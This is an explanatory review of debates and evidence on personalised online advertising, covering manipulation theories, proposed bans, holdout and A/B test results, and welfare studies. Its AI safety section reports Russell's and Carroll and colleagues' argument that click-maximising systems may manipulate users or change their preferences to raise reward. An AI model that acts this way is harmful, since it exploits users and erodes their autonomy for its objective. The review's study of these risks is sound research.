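Calo argues that digital firms can find out which mistakes each person tends to make, rather than relying on tactics that work on shoppers in general, such as prices ending in 99 cents. He describes "persuasion profiling", which means testing different pitches for the same product to find which kind works on whom. A person who likes to follow the crowd sees toothpaste described as "best selling", while someone who reacts to scarcity sees "while supplies last". A firm can also use one weakness to discover others, which Calo calls "disclosure ratcheting". For example, a casual-looking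 website makes some people more willing to admit to risky behaviour, and their answers help the firm choose its next approach.

Timing matters as well as wording. Calo cites a marketing study that claimed women feel less attractive on Monday mornings and advised companies to sell beauty products at such "prime vulnerability moments". He imagines a man trying to stop snacking who gets a text from the nearest doughnut shop when he is least able to resist.

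Calo disputes the claim that none of this is new by pointing to the limits sellers used to face. A good salesperson could read a customer's watch, accent and mood, but could serve only a few people and could not redesign the shop for each one. Mass advertising reached millions with much the same message. Digital firms can tailor a pitch to each person and still reach millions, which Calo calls the "systemization of the personal". In 2014 he thought most online advertising still matched ads to people, and personalised pitches were only starting to appear. Amazon's television ads have moved some way towards such pitches by changing the headline and button according to how close a viewer seems to be to buying.

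Calo does not object to all personalisation. A website that enlarges its text for someone with poor eyesight is using personal data to help her. He thinks regulators should step in only where the interests of the firm and the consumer clearly diverge. His example is a florist that raises its price for a customer because it knows she has just had a fight with her spouse.

Susser and colleagues argue that the main harm is to autonomy, a person's ability to make decisions she recognises as her own. They discuss a leaked Facebook document that, according to a 2017 report in an Australian newspaper, described how advertisers could reach teenagers as young as 14 when they felt "worthless" or "insecure". Facebook called the report misleading and denied that it targeted ads in this way. Susser and colleagues say that the practice, if it took place, would undoubtedly be manipulative. In their view,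 it would wrong the teenager even if she liked what she bought.

### The case for a ban

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, called in March 2022 for a ban on targeting ads by people's online behaviour. It argued mainly that behavioural data makes ads more profitable, which gives sites and apps a reason to collect as much of it as they can, and that the data can end up with hedge funds, police forces or military intelligence. Rules against particular kinds of bad ads would leave that incentive in place.

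EFF also argues that targeting gives dishonest advertisers an advantage. A person selling a fake remedy doesn't need to know who is gullible, because a system like Facebook's can run automatic experiments to find out who responds. Targeting can also lead to discrimination. If an advertiser gives a platform a discriminatory list of customers and asks it to find similar people, the new audience will be discriminatory too.

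EFF's proposed ban covers searches, pages visited, apps used, content viewed and the hour a person goes online, as well as location and health data from phones and fitness trackers. It would apply to any company that delivers ads. Data brokers could not supply lists based on online behaviour if they knew, or recklessly ignored, that someone would use the lists to deliver ads. The ban has two exceptions, both based on what the person is doing at that moment. A nature magazine could still show readers an ad for hiking boots, and a restaurant could still advertise to people currently in its city.

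The Banning Surveillance Advertising Act, which three Democrats introduced in the US Congress in January 2022, took a similar approach. It would have stopped companies that deliver ads from using personal information to target them, but still allowed targeting by broad location or by the content a person was viewing, according to National Law Review's *Federal Ban on Targeted Advertising* (2022). Consumers could have sued for up to $5,000 per violation. The sponsors argued that advertisers do not need personal data to target ads effectively, according to Kelley Drye's *Targeted Advertising in the Crosshairs*. The Markup's *Is Momentum Shifting Toward a Ban on Behavioral Advertising* (2022) reported that European lawmakers working on the Digital Services Act considered options from a total ban to modest transparency rules.

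Congress did not pass the bill, which Daniel Castro of ITIF called "a very extreme proposal". Vladeck, who shares the critics' concerns, replied to Calo that his arguments were powerful. But he thought that regulators could deal with some of the worst abuses under existing law, and that some restrictions on advertising might violate the constitutional right to free speech. EFF repeated its call for a full ban in *DraftKings Is Using AI to Supercharge the Harms of Online Behavioral Advertising* (Nishar, 2026), after the *New York Times* reported that a betting company was using AI to find losing gamblers and send them promotions.

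### AI safety researchers and the objective

Calo criticises firms that profit from people's weaknesses. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, sees a problem that could arise even in a well-meaning firm. His *Written Testimony* (2023) to a US Senate subcommittee describes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine an objective and the machine finds a way to achieve it. The danger is that the objective leaves out things people care about. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), he argued that nobody can list all of those things and weight them correctly.

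Russell applies this argument to the systems that choose posts on social media. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, quotes the passage from his book *Human Compatible*. For a system that maximises clicks, Russell writes, "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to find out what people like and show it to them. In *Stuart Russell Statement*, also written for senators, he lists the gradual modification of people's preferences and personalities among the risks of current AI.

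Russell was writing about posts, but ad systems also learn from clicks. Suppose a person with varied interests clicks 2% of the ads she sees, while a regular gambler clicks 6% of betting ads. If seeing betting ads for a few months would turn her into a regular gambler, a system designed to maximise total clicks during and after those months could get more clicks by showing them to her. This could happen without any engineer intending it or even knowing about it.

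Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, focus on this kind of unintended manipulation. Their example is a system that draws someone into a long video series. She keeps watching because she doesn't want to feel that she wasted the hours she has already spent on it. The system is only repeating what has increased viewing before.

If the objective is at fault, restricting the data may not be enough. Russell proposes that machines try to satisfy human preferences while staying uncertain what those preferences are. That alone doesn't solve the problem if the machine can also change the preferences. Carroll and colleagues discuss asking people what they would want on reflection, such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and later asking whether they approve of how they have changed. They note that a platform may have commercial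 reasons to ignore the answers.

The forum post concedes that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change people's preferences but says current systems probably don't. Making someone more predictable is hard, and the post suggests that any benefit to the system would be lost in random variation. That benefit would also be small compared with the benefit of showing people what they already like.

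### Sceptics about targeting

Sceptics have similar doubts about personalised advertising in general. In *Subprime Attention Crisis* (2020), Tim Hwang, who once worked on AI policy at Google, compared online advertising to the market in risky mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. Buyers in both markets paid for something they could not easily inspect, and many of the people advising them profited from high prices. An advertiser may pay for impressions that nobody looked at or that a bot generated. On this view, firms' heavy spending on targeting is weak evidence that it works.

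The economists Randall Lewis and Justin Rao argued in 2015 that advertisers struggle to tell whether their ads pay. If a campaign costs 10 cents per person and the shop keeps a third of each sale as profit, the campaign has to raise sales by 30 cents per person to break even. Most people buy nothing and a few spend hundreds of dollars, so spending might have a standard deviation of $75. A test with 100,000 people in each group would measure the effect on sales only to within about 66 cents per person either way. It could not reliably distinguish a worthless campaign from one that earned back twice its cost.

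Advertisers who don't run such tests may credit their ads with purchases that people would have made anyway, as with the woman who had shoes in her basket. Sceptics think critics make a related mistake when they treat the industry's sales claims as proof of its power over people. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, used data from Facebook to target voters. Susser and colleagues consider its methods manipulative but concede that nobody knows how well those methods worked.

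Calo finds the claim that advertising creates little demand hard to reconcile with how much companies spend on it. A sceptic could answer that people also spend heavily during bubbles. Other critics welcome part of the sceptics' case. Katharina Kopp of the Center for Digital Democracy, which supported the US bill, told reporters there was "little evidence" that contextual ads would be less effective than ads based on personal data. If contextual ads do work as well, a ban would cost businesses little, but it would also be harder to argue that personal data gives advertisers unusual power over the average person. The privacy argument for a ban would still hold, because collecting the data can harm people even if the ads don't work.

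### Four definitions of manipulation

People who call an ad manipulative may mean different things. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, in which someone intentionally affects another person's decision in a way she is not aware of. They contrast it with persuasion, which openly gives her reasons or incentives, and with coercion, which leaves her only one acceptable option.

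Their example is a man who loves martinis but ought not to drink. If his friends parade martinis in front of him, they tempt him openly, so he is still making his own decision, even if a bad one. If they instead post articles about the calories in alcohol, knowing that he will see the articles but won't realise why they posted them, they manipulate him, even though he makes a better decision as a result.

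Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) object in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* that a guilt trip can be manipulative even when its target knows what is going on. Susser and colleagues reply that a person who recognises a guilt trip can weigh it like any other consideration. If she gives in, she has either acted on a bad reason or, if she could not resist, been coerced.

Calo focuses on firms that exploit the gap between what a person would do if she pursued her own interests well and what she does when someone pushes on her known flaws. The doughnut shop's text counts as exploitation even if the man understands exactly why he received it. It is hard to tell what he would have done without the flaw, but Calo replies that courts already make comparable judgements when they decide whether influence was "undue" or a contract term "unconscionable".

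The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who helped to popularise the idea of nudges, considers an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity to reflect and deliberate. He rejects hiddenness as the test because it is unclear how much someone would have to disclose. For example, a government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets doesn't also explain the psychology behind them. Susser and colleagues answer that smokers can easily guess what the pictures are for. They think Sunstein's word "sufficiently" is the bigger problem. Sunstein allows that manipulating a kidnapper to free a victim could be justified. But if it is justified, one could say that the kidnapper's reasoning was sufficiently engaged, and then it would not be manipulation under Sunstein's definition.

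AI researchers often begin with incentives. Carroll and colleagues say a system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. This approach is practical because researchers can look for an incentive in how engineers set up the training, without having to establish anyone's intent. Some researchers count all intentional influence by a system as manipulation, whether or not it does harm. Carroll and colleagues think that is too broad, because it would include a maths tutor that orders exercises so that students learn more. They add that a system may not act on an incentive, and that a system with no incentive could manipulate someone by chance.

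They therefore also consider intent. A machine has intent in this sense if it acts as if it were planning how its behaviour will affect its objective. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that a court could instead infer intent from the designers' aims, the product's purpose or the harm that someone should have foreseen.

### A discount at eleven at night

Suppose a clothes shop pays a platform to advertise a genuine 20% discount. One customer often overspends at about 11 p.m. and regrets it the next morning. The platform shows her the ad at 11, and the offer ends at midnight. The table applies each definition to four versions of this ad.

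| Version of the ad | Hidden influence | Exploited weakness | Bypassed reasoning | System has an incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A marketer picks 11 p.m. because she overspends then | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| The system learns the hour from her purchases, and nobody at either company knows | Unclear | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| The ad says it appears now because she often overspends at this hour | No | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
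| The marketer picks 11 p.m., but the offer lasts a week | Yes | Less clearly | Probably not | Yes |

Susser and colleagues would call the discount itself persuasion, because it is an open incentive. But the reason for its timing is hidden, and she would probably assume that everyone got the offer at about the same time. If the ad explains the timing, the influence is no longer hidden, and she is in the position of the man whose friends parade martinis in front of him. Under Calo's account, the ad is still manipulation, because she may spend just as much and regret it just as deeply.

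Calo's account has its own difficulty here, because the price went down. If she had planned to buy a coat that week, the ad saved her money. If she would otherwise have bought nothing, the discount led her to spend 80% of the full price on a coat she didn't want. The platform logs the same click and purchase in both cases.

Intent becomes hard to judge when the system finds the hour by itself. Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefited from it. The ad system could have chosen another hour, it records purchases, and a purchase counts as a reward. Whether it foresaw that the ad would cause the purchase depends on whether engineers trained it on lift or only on conversions. Neither kind of model needs to represent that she is overspending. If the system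 had picked 11 p.m. at random while exploring, Carroll and colleagues would be inclined to call the influence accidental.

The answer to the incentive test is yes in every row. It would also be yes for a noon discount offered to a careful shopper who had been waiting for a sale, so the test alone can't distinguish a harmful ad from a helpful one. EFF's ban doesn't need a definition. It would forbid all four versions, because each uses her past behaviour to decide when to show the ad, and the noon discount too if the platform had targeted it the same way.

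### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions that evidence can help to answer:

1. **Persuasion:** do tailored ads change what people do more than ordinary ads would?
2. **Welfare:** do users gain or lose from personalisation overall?
3. **Exposure:** do harmful ads reach the people most likely to be hurt?
4. **Incentives:** does a learning system have a reason to change its users?
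5. **Experiments:** can a system safely try out ads on people to see how they respond?

The table sets out the answers that each view needs, or that would help it most.

| Question | Defenders | Critics | AI safety researchers | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Yes, mainly because people see more relevant products | Yes, partly because the ads exploit weaknesses | Yes, though small effects could be enough if they build up | Very little |
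| Welfare | Most users gain | Many users lose money, privacy or control over their decisions | Users can lose while the system's reward rises | The ads themselves make little difference |
| Exposure | Seldom, and rules against bad advertisers can prevent it | Often, because targeting finds these people | It can happen without anyone choosing it | Targeting is too inaccurate to do this well |
| Incentives | No, or the need to keep customers restrains it | Not essential, since firms already have a motive | Yes | Perhaps in theory, but the effect is too weak to matter |
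| Experiments | Yes, with ordinary safeguards | Only with outside limits or ethical review | Only with limits on what the system may try | Mostly, and advertisers need more of them to measure lift |

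## Whether tailored ads change what people do

People who say that personalised ads "work" may mean that the system finds people who were likely to buy anyway, or that an ad tailored to someone makes them more likely to buy than a general ad would. The critics' argument about persuasion depends on the second claim, because a system can find likely buyers without influencing anyone.

An advertiser can't use an ad log to tell the two apart. Suppose a shoe shop's tailored ad reaches 10,000 people whom the platform picked as likely buyers, and 200 of them buy. To learn what the ad contributed, the shop would have to randomly divide the people the platform picks into three groups: one that gets the tailored ad, one that gets a general ad, and one that gets no ad from the shop. Researchers call the last group a holdout. The table shows three possible results.

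| Group of 10,000 people | Ads only find buyers | Ads persuade, but tailoring adds nothing | Tailoring persuades |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ad | 200 purchases | 150 | 150 |
| General ad | 200 | 200 | 160 |
| Tailored ad | 200 | 200 | 200 |

In all three cases the log contains 200 purchases after the tailored ad. The number of clicks could also be the same, since a woman who has already decided to buy the shoes may click the ad as the quickest way to the shop. Comparing purchases in the group shown the tailored ad with purchases in the holdout group gives the ad's lift, which is the number of purchases it caused. Measuring the effect of tailoring also requires the group shown the general ad, which an ordinary holdout test does not include.

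### Ads matched to personality

The best-known field evidence on tailoring comes from three Facebook campaigns that together reached more than 3.5 million people. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues matched the ads to people's personalities and reported the results in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017). Facebook did not let advertisers target people by personality, so the researchers targeted them by their "Likes", the pages and topics they had marked as interests. A database of millions of users who had taken a 100-question personality test showed which Likes went with which traits. For example, liking "Stargate" or "Computers" suggested an introvert, and liking "Making People Laugh" suggested an extravert.

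The first campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women for seven days. Some ads were meant to appeal to extraverts and others to introverts, and the team aimed both kinds at both audiences.

| Audience | Ad | People reached | Clicks | Purchases | Purchases per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introverts | Introvert (matched) | 762,197 | 2,637 | 121 | 15.9 |
| Introverts | Extravert | 762,218 | 2,710 | 62 | 8.1 |
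| Extraverts | Extravert (matched) | 814,308 | 2,573 | 117 | 14.4 |
| Extraverts | Introvert | 791,270 | 2,426 | 90 | 11.4 |

Women in the matched groups were 1.54 times as likely to buy (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 1.90), which is about five more purchases per 100,000 people. Matching raised sales but made no difference to clicks.

The second campaign advertised a crossword app to people who scored high or low on openness, roughly a taste for novelty. Ads matched to a person's openness got 1.38 times as many clicks and 1.31 times as many installs as mismatched ads. Nearly all the gain in installs came from people low in openness, 0.96% of whom installed the app after the matched ad and 0.41% after the mismatched one. In the third campaign, the audience for a puzzle game already leaned towards introversion. The team replaced the company's excitable text with "Phew! Hard day? How about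 a puzzle to wind down with?", and installs rose from 0.32% to 0.37%. The team did not show these two ads to extraverts, so the calmer text may have worked better whatever the viewer's personality, though the team reports further evidence that this was not the whole explanation.

The figure of 1.54 compares ads that matched people's personality with ads that didn't, but a retailer with no personality data would show everyone the single ad that did best overall. In the beauty campaign that was the introvert ad, with about 13.6 purchases per 100,000 people across both audiences. Matching produced about 15.1, a gain of 11%. That gain comes from extraverts, who made 117 purchases with the extravert ad and 90 with the introvert ad, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. For the crossword app, the ad written for people low in openness got more installs per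 person from both audiences than the other ad did, so showing it to everyone would have worked at least as well as matching.

### Different ads reach different people

In 2018 Dean Eckles and two other researchers objected that Facebook had not assigned people to the ads at random. The same person could see both matched and mismatched ads, and Facebook's delivery system sent each ad to the people it predicted would respond. The matched ads may therefore have reached people who were more inclined to buy than those who saw the mismatched ads.

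In their *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues accepted that this could undermine field studies in general but thought it unlikely to explain their own results, because the same pattern had appeared in several campaigns with different designs. They also suggested that other researchers repeat the work with Facebook's newer tools for A/B tests, which compare two versions of an ad.

Because the study showed each ad to both audiences, the effect of matching can't be explained simply by one ad being better or by extraverts buying more. But Facebook could still have shown the introvert ad to introverts who were more likely to buy than the introverts who saw the extravert ad.

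Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, explain how the same thing happens in A/B tests. The platform randomly decides who is eligible for ad A and who for ad B. It then predicts how each person would respond to the ad they are eligible for, and enters that ad in auctions on that basis. Each ad is therefore shown to the people who suit it, so the two ads reach different kinds of people, which researchers call divergent delivery. The platform reports one total for each ad, without saying which kinds of people saw it.

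Braun and Schwartz illustrate it with two kinds of users, "Poets" and "Quants", and two ads, one built on words and one on numbers. The table treats their figures as extra sales per 1,000 people who see the ad.

| Ad | Effect on Poets | Effect on Quants | Quants among its viewers | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 12 | 31 | 42% | 20 |
| Numbers | 8 | 29 | 74% | 24 |

The words ad worked better on both groups, but the numbers ad got the better overall result because the platform showed it mostly to Quants, who respond more to either ad. If Quants had made up 57% of each ad's viewers, the words ad would have had the better result, 23 to 20. An advertiser can't correct for this, because the platform doesn't disclose who is a Poet and who is a Quant.

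In 2018, Braun and Schwartz tested recruitment ads on Facebook with the City of Detroit. They targeted everyone aged 18 to 40 within 20 miles of City Hall, regardless of sex. Women made up 52.2% of the people who saw ads for domestic violence officers, which pictured mostly women, but 47.4% of those who saw ads with a male patrol officer in the foreground. Each ad had a holdout group, so the test could fairly estimate the ad's lift among the people who received it. But comparing two ads' lifts would still have mixed the effect of the ads with the effect of their different audiences.

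Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) measured the problem on a much larger scale in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*. Four of the five authors work for Meta, one of them part-time. The team compared the audiences in each test on 86 features, including the 72 numbers in an embedding that Meta uses to rank ads. In 181,890 A/B tests, 22% of the differences were larger than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful gap, compared with 0.16% in 3,204 tests with a holdout.

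Burtch and colleagues argue that advertisers can reduce the problem by giving every version the same goal, audience, budget, bidding and placement. They found no imbalance in tests set up this way, but the sample had only three, and a search over two years found just 17 more. Braun and Schwartz warn that audiences balanced by age and sex may still differ in ways the platform doesn't report. The embedding partly addresses that worry because it holds most of Meta's ad-relevant information about a person, but 20 tests are few. The A/B tools that Matz and colleagues recommended would settle the dispute over their study only if researchers matched these settings across versions.

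### What holdout tests have measured

Facebook runs a holdout test by randomly assigning each person in the target audience to a test group or a control group. The ad enters auctions for both groups, but when it wins an auction for someone in the control group, Facebook shows the runner-up instead. Facebook then compares the whole test group, including people who never saw the ad, with the whole control group. Comparing people who saw the ad with people who didn't would be misleading, because people who spend a lot of time online are more likely both to see an ad and to buy things online.

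Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, collected 663 such experiments begun in the United States between November 2019 and March 2020. They tested whether an advertiser could get the same answers without a holdout, using two statistical methods that compare people who saw the ad with similar people who did not. The methods used more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user.

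| Outcome | Median lift in the experiments | Machine-learning estimate | Matching estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a product page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as a purchase or registration | 5% | 24% | 64% |

A lift of 5% means that of every 1,050 purchases by people who saw the campaign, about 1,000 would have happened without it. The other methods gave far higher figures because they could not fully correct for Facebook showing the ads to people who were likely to buy. Those methods used richer data than most advertisers can get, so an advertiser's own estimates are probably no more accurate.

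The sample is limited to advertisers that chose to run experiments and to tests with at least a million people in the test group. The figures compare showing an ad with showing no ad, so they don't measure how much of the lift came from tailoring.

Measuring the contribution of tailoring is harder still, for a statistical reason. If a share p of people buy, and a test has to detect a difference of d between two groups, each group needs roughly this many people:

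n = 16p / d²

Suppose that one person in 1,000 buys a product without seeing an ad. To have about an 80% chance of detecting a 5% increase in purchases at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs 6.4 million people in each group. If a general ad increases purchases by 5% and a tailored one by 6%, the difference is a fifth as large, so detecting it takes 25 times as many people, or 160 million in each group.

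In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) warned that advertisers struggle to tell whether ads pay. They based this on 25 experiments by large US retailers and brokerages, and most of the experiments reached millions of customers. In the median experiment, the confidence interval for the return on ad spending was more than 100 percentage points wide. According to a World Bank blog post on a working-paper version, only 10 of the 25 experiments were large enough to detect any effect on customers, and only three could distinguish a return of zero from one of 50%.

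Ads can have a real but small effect. In *Privacy-Robust Incrementality Measurement for Advertising Systems under Signal Loss*, Shekhar and Howard (2026) use two million records from the advertising company Criteo to calculate that ads led to 1.12 extra conversions per 1,000 people. They also find that if privacy rules hide or blur enough conversions, no method can reliably determine whether an ad had a worthwhile effect.

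### Messages written by language models

Writing a separate message for each person used to be too expensive for advertisers, but language models have made it cheap. To test whether tailoring makes a message more persuasive, researchers have to separate its effect from the effects of the writing quality and the strength of the argument. If a model's tailored message beats a general one written by a person, any of the three could be the cause. Meta's AdLlama, for example, raised click-through rates without tailoring its text to individual readers. A cleaner test would have one model write both a tailored and a general message, with the same argument and length, and show each reader one of them at random.

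Researchers disagree about how much tailoring is likely to add. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) identifies the disputed assumption that different groups respond differently to the same message. If one message works best on everyone, as one ad seemed to for installs of the crossword app, even knowing each reader perfectly doesn't help in choosing between messages. According to the paper, most scholars are nevertheless convinced that tailored messages persuade. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) is less positive about tailoring political messages. Campaign staff clearly believe in it, but some of the research has found only "muted and conditional" effects.

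Disclosure may do little to protect people. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) describes a pop-up that warns readers when a political message fits their personality suspiciously well. The targeted messages kept an advantage despite the warning. Susser and colleagues would not count the late-night discount as manipulation if the customer were told why it was offered at that hour, but this result suggests that it might still persuade the customer almost as well as an unexplained one. Earlier researchers had found that people spot targeted ads more easily after learning about their own personalities, but had not measured whether the ads then persuaded them less.

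Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that personalised messages written by ChatGPT influenced people more than non-personalised ones. The seven sub-studies had 1,788 participants in total, an average of about 255 each. Studies of that size can miss small effects and overestimate the ones they detect. Participants also probably read the messages more attentively than people read ads while scrolling, so the result is better evidence that tailoring can persuade than of how much it would increase an advertiser's sales.

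### Cambridge Analytica

Many people first heard of psychological targeting through Cambridge Analytica. In 2016 its chief executive, Alexander Nix, promoted its supposed success in changing votes. According to *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), the method was to infer voters' personalities from their online behaviour and write messages that exploited their vulnerabilities. The company worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and closed in 2018, after several countries opened investigations.

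A British parliamentary committee concluded that relentless targeting of people's fears and prejudices was "more invasive than obviously false information" and contributed to a "democratic crisis". This judgement of the practice doesn't show how many votes Cambridge Analytica changed. During the scandal over the company, Stanford Graduate School of Business quoted Michal Kosinski, one of the researchers behind the personality-matched ads, as saying that such targeting was effective for mass persuasion. He had never worked for Cambridge Analytica, and his team's Facebook campaigns had sold cosmetics and games.

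Political campaigns also use targeting to reach people who already agree with them. Freelon, González-Bailón and colleagues found that most presidential ads on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US election were aimed at the parties' own supporters. If those people then vote for the party, the ads may have had little influence on their vote.

### How large an effect each view needs

Defenders of tailored ads need to show that the ads produce enough extra sales to cover their cost. At the rate in the Criteo data, an advertiser that makes $40 on each conversion breaks even if reaching 1,000 people costs about $45. Defenders do not need to show that tailoring changes anyone's mind, as long as the ads reach the people who can use the products.

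Online ads produced a median lift of 5% on purchases and other late outcomes and 29% on early ones, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they do almost nothing. A milder scepticism fits the evidence well, because advertisers that don't use a holdout are likely to credit their ads with several times as many purchases as the ads caused, and nobody has shown that personality matching does much better than the best single ad.

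The critics' argument depends on ads having a large effect on some people, which is possible even if the average effect is small. Suppose an ad has no effect on 99 people in 100 and raises the remaining person's chance of buying by ten percentage points. The average chance then rises by 0.1 percentage points, which is close to the figure from Criteo. A test that reports only averages would give the same result if the ad raised everyone's chance by 0.1 points.

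The effect of a single ad could be even smaller and still concern AI safety researchers, as long as it lasts. If each ad raised someone's interest in gambling by 0.1% and the effect never faded, 1,000 ads would multiply that interest by about 2.7. These experiments don't show whether such effects fade. The median test in Gordon and colleagues' sample ran for 30 days, and few people would see 1,000 ads for one kind of product in that time.

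## Whether users gain or lose from personalisation

Higher sales don't show whether an ad left the buyer better off. The woman who saw the pram ad may have spent less time searching, or she may have bought a more expensive pram than she needed. Economists have tried several ways to measure how ads affect welfare, their term for how well off people are.

### What researchers can measure

One approach is to ask how much money a person would want to give up a service for a month, which economists call her willingness to accept. If people who see ads would give up Facebook for less than people who see none, the ads presumably make Facebook worse for them. Researchers can attach real payments to the question, which discourages careless answers. But the answers measure only what Facebook is worth to people. Someone who regrets buying a $200 coat she saw in an ad may blame the shop or herself, and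 still want the same amount to give up Facebook.

Other researchers look at the price and quality of the products. These are closer to what shoppers care about, but someone who didn't want a coat still loses by buying one, even if it is good and fairly priced.

*Economics of Targeted Advertising*, a paper from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), points out that people pay for free websites with their time and attention as well as their data. Time spent on a site is hard to interpret, because people stay longer both on sites they enjoy and on sites they can't stop using. Clicks are also ambiguous. In *Behavioral advertising and consumer welfare*, a set of slides for the FTC, Acquisti argues that the higher click rates of targeted ads are mainly evidence about search costs (the effort of finding a product), not about whether people benefit overall.

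The simplest way to study whether users gain or lose from personalisation is to ask them whether they want personalised ads. However, their answers don't require them to give anything up, and they may not know which ad settings they have or what a platform does with their data.

Regret is easy to miss with any of these methods because it may come weeks after the purchase. Harm to a few people is also easy to miss. The largest study reports the result for the median user, the one in the middle when researchers rank everyone, and that result would hardly change if one person in a hundred lost a great deal.

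### Facebook with and without ads

Since 2013, Facebook has kept ads out of the main feed of a random 0.5% of its users. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) used this group to measure how ads affect the value users get from Facebook. In March and April 2022, the researchers surveyed 53,083 users in 13 countries, some with ads and some without. They offered each person a random amount between $5 and $100 to deactivate Facebook for a month, and said they would carry out the offer for some of those who accepted. From the share of people who refused each amount, they estimated the payment that half of users would turn down.

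That payment was $31.95 for users without ads and $31.04 for users with them. The difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of ads on Facebook's value to the median user runs from a loss of $3.06 a month to a gain of $1.25. The team also found no significant difference within any region, or among heavier or lighter users.

A loss of $3.06 would be about a tenth of what people wanted for giving up Facebook. It would be close to the $3.18 a month that Facebook earned per user worldwide at the time, but far below the $16.10 it earned in the United States and Canada. If the overall result holds for Americans, ads fund Facebook at fairly little loss to the typical American user. In countries where Facebook earns much less per user, the study is more compatible with users losing nearly as much from the ads as Facebook earns from them.

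Users who saw ads also spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than those who didn't, but valued it about as highly, so time spent can fall without a similar fall in value. The ads may have sent them to other sites or taken the place of more absorbing posts.

The study has several limitations. Only about 4% of the people who saw the survey invitation ended up in the sample, although the team weighted the answers to represent all users. Of the 381 people who had said yes and later received their offer by email, 170 accepted and 113 stayed off Facebook for the month, so some may have underestimated how much money they would want for doing so. People who hated the ads enough to leave Facebook would be missing from the sample, but the two groups had been members for almost the same length of time, which suggests that few had left for that reason. Four of the seven authors work for Meta, and a fifth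 did so during the research.

The study's main limit is that it compares personalised ads only with no ads. The effects of useful and irritating ads may have cancelled out, in which case better targeting would help users and worse targeting would hurt them. The result is good evidence that Facebook's ads do not make Facebook much worse for the median user, but it can't show whether ads chosen without personal data would have been any worse.

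*The Welfare Effects of Ad-Blocking* (Lin, Cheyre and Acquisti, 2024), a preliminary draft, reports an experiment with results less favourable to ads. People who were asked to remove their ad-blockers reported a worse experience online and less satisfaction with recent purchases. Among people who had not used an ad-blocker before, the researchers found that installing one led to fewer regrets about purchases and better subjective well-being. These measures pick up some of the regret that the Facebook study could miss.

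Defenders can reply that participants knew whether they had a blocker, so those who had one may have reported a calmer internet because they expected it. An ad-blocker also works across the whole web, where pop-ups and flashing banners are probably more annoying than an ad in a feed. The experiment doesn't isolate personalisation either, since a blocker removes ads whether or not they are personalised.

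### Swapping one person's ads for another's

To isolate the effect of personalisation, researchers have to keep the number of ads the same and change only how well the ads suit each person. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, did this with 1,810 American Facebook users who installed a browser extension on their computers. For six weeks the extension only recorded what they did. Then, for one group, it replaced each person's ads with ones Facebook had recently chosen for other participants. For a comparison group, it went through the same steps but replaced each ad with itself.

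People who were shown ads chosen for other users clicked on fewer ads, a drop of 0.25 standard deviations. Their time on Facebook did not clearly change in the first six weeks, but over 19 weeks it fell by 13%, or 1.7 minutes a day, and they saw 13% fewer posts and comments. The researchers suggest that people only gradually came to see Facebook as less relevant to them.

Seeing fewer ads made less difference than seeing worse ones. For another group, the extension hid most ads, cutting their share of what people saw by 82%. This group's time on Facebook rose by about 6% over six weeks, which could have been due to chance.

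Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues conclude that both users and the platform may benefit from targeting. Their study is the best evidence the defenders have, because it tests personalisation directly, during months of people's ordinary Facebook use. A critic could answer that people may also spend more time on a service that exploits them. Willingness to accept could help decide between these readings. The study that measured it found no clear effect from swapping the ads, but its sample was far smaller than the Facebook study's, and its estimate was too imprecise to rule out a gain or loss of several dollars a month.

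The swap was also fairly mild. The replacement ads had been shown to other American adults who used Facebook on a computer, and the average demographic gap between a person and an advertiser's usual audience grew by only 11%. The extension could not swap video ads. It recorded only browser activity, so participants may have spent some of the missing time on their phones, where Facebook still chose their ads.

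The experiment also didn't measure the benefits of greater privacy. Facebook went on collecting data about everyone in it, including people who saw other users' ads, so the comparison shows what people lose when their ads fit them badly, but not what they would gain if companies tracked them less. That gain is the main reason groups such as the EFF want a ban.

*Advertising and the Cost of Search* (Acquisti, Cheyre and Firullo, 2026) is a registered plan to analyse a trial that comes closer to the choice lawmakers face. For three months, 1,200 Americans are to browse the web with an ad-blocker, with a tool that stops tracking so that ads depend only on the page being viewed, or with neither. Comparing the last two groups isolates the effect of personalisation. The researchers will measure how much and for how long people search before buying something, and how satisfied they are afterwards.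 They will also separate searches people began on their own from those that followed a click on an ad, because helping someone reach a goal she already had is a clearer benefit than giving her a new one.

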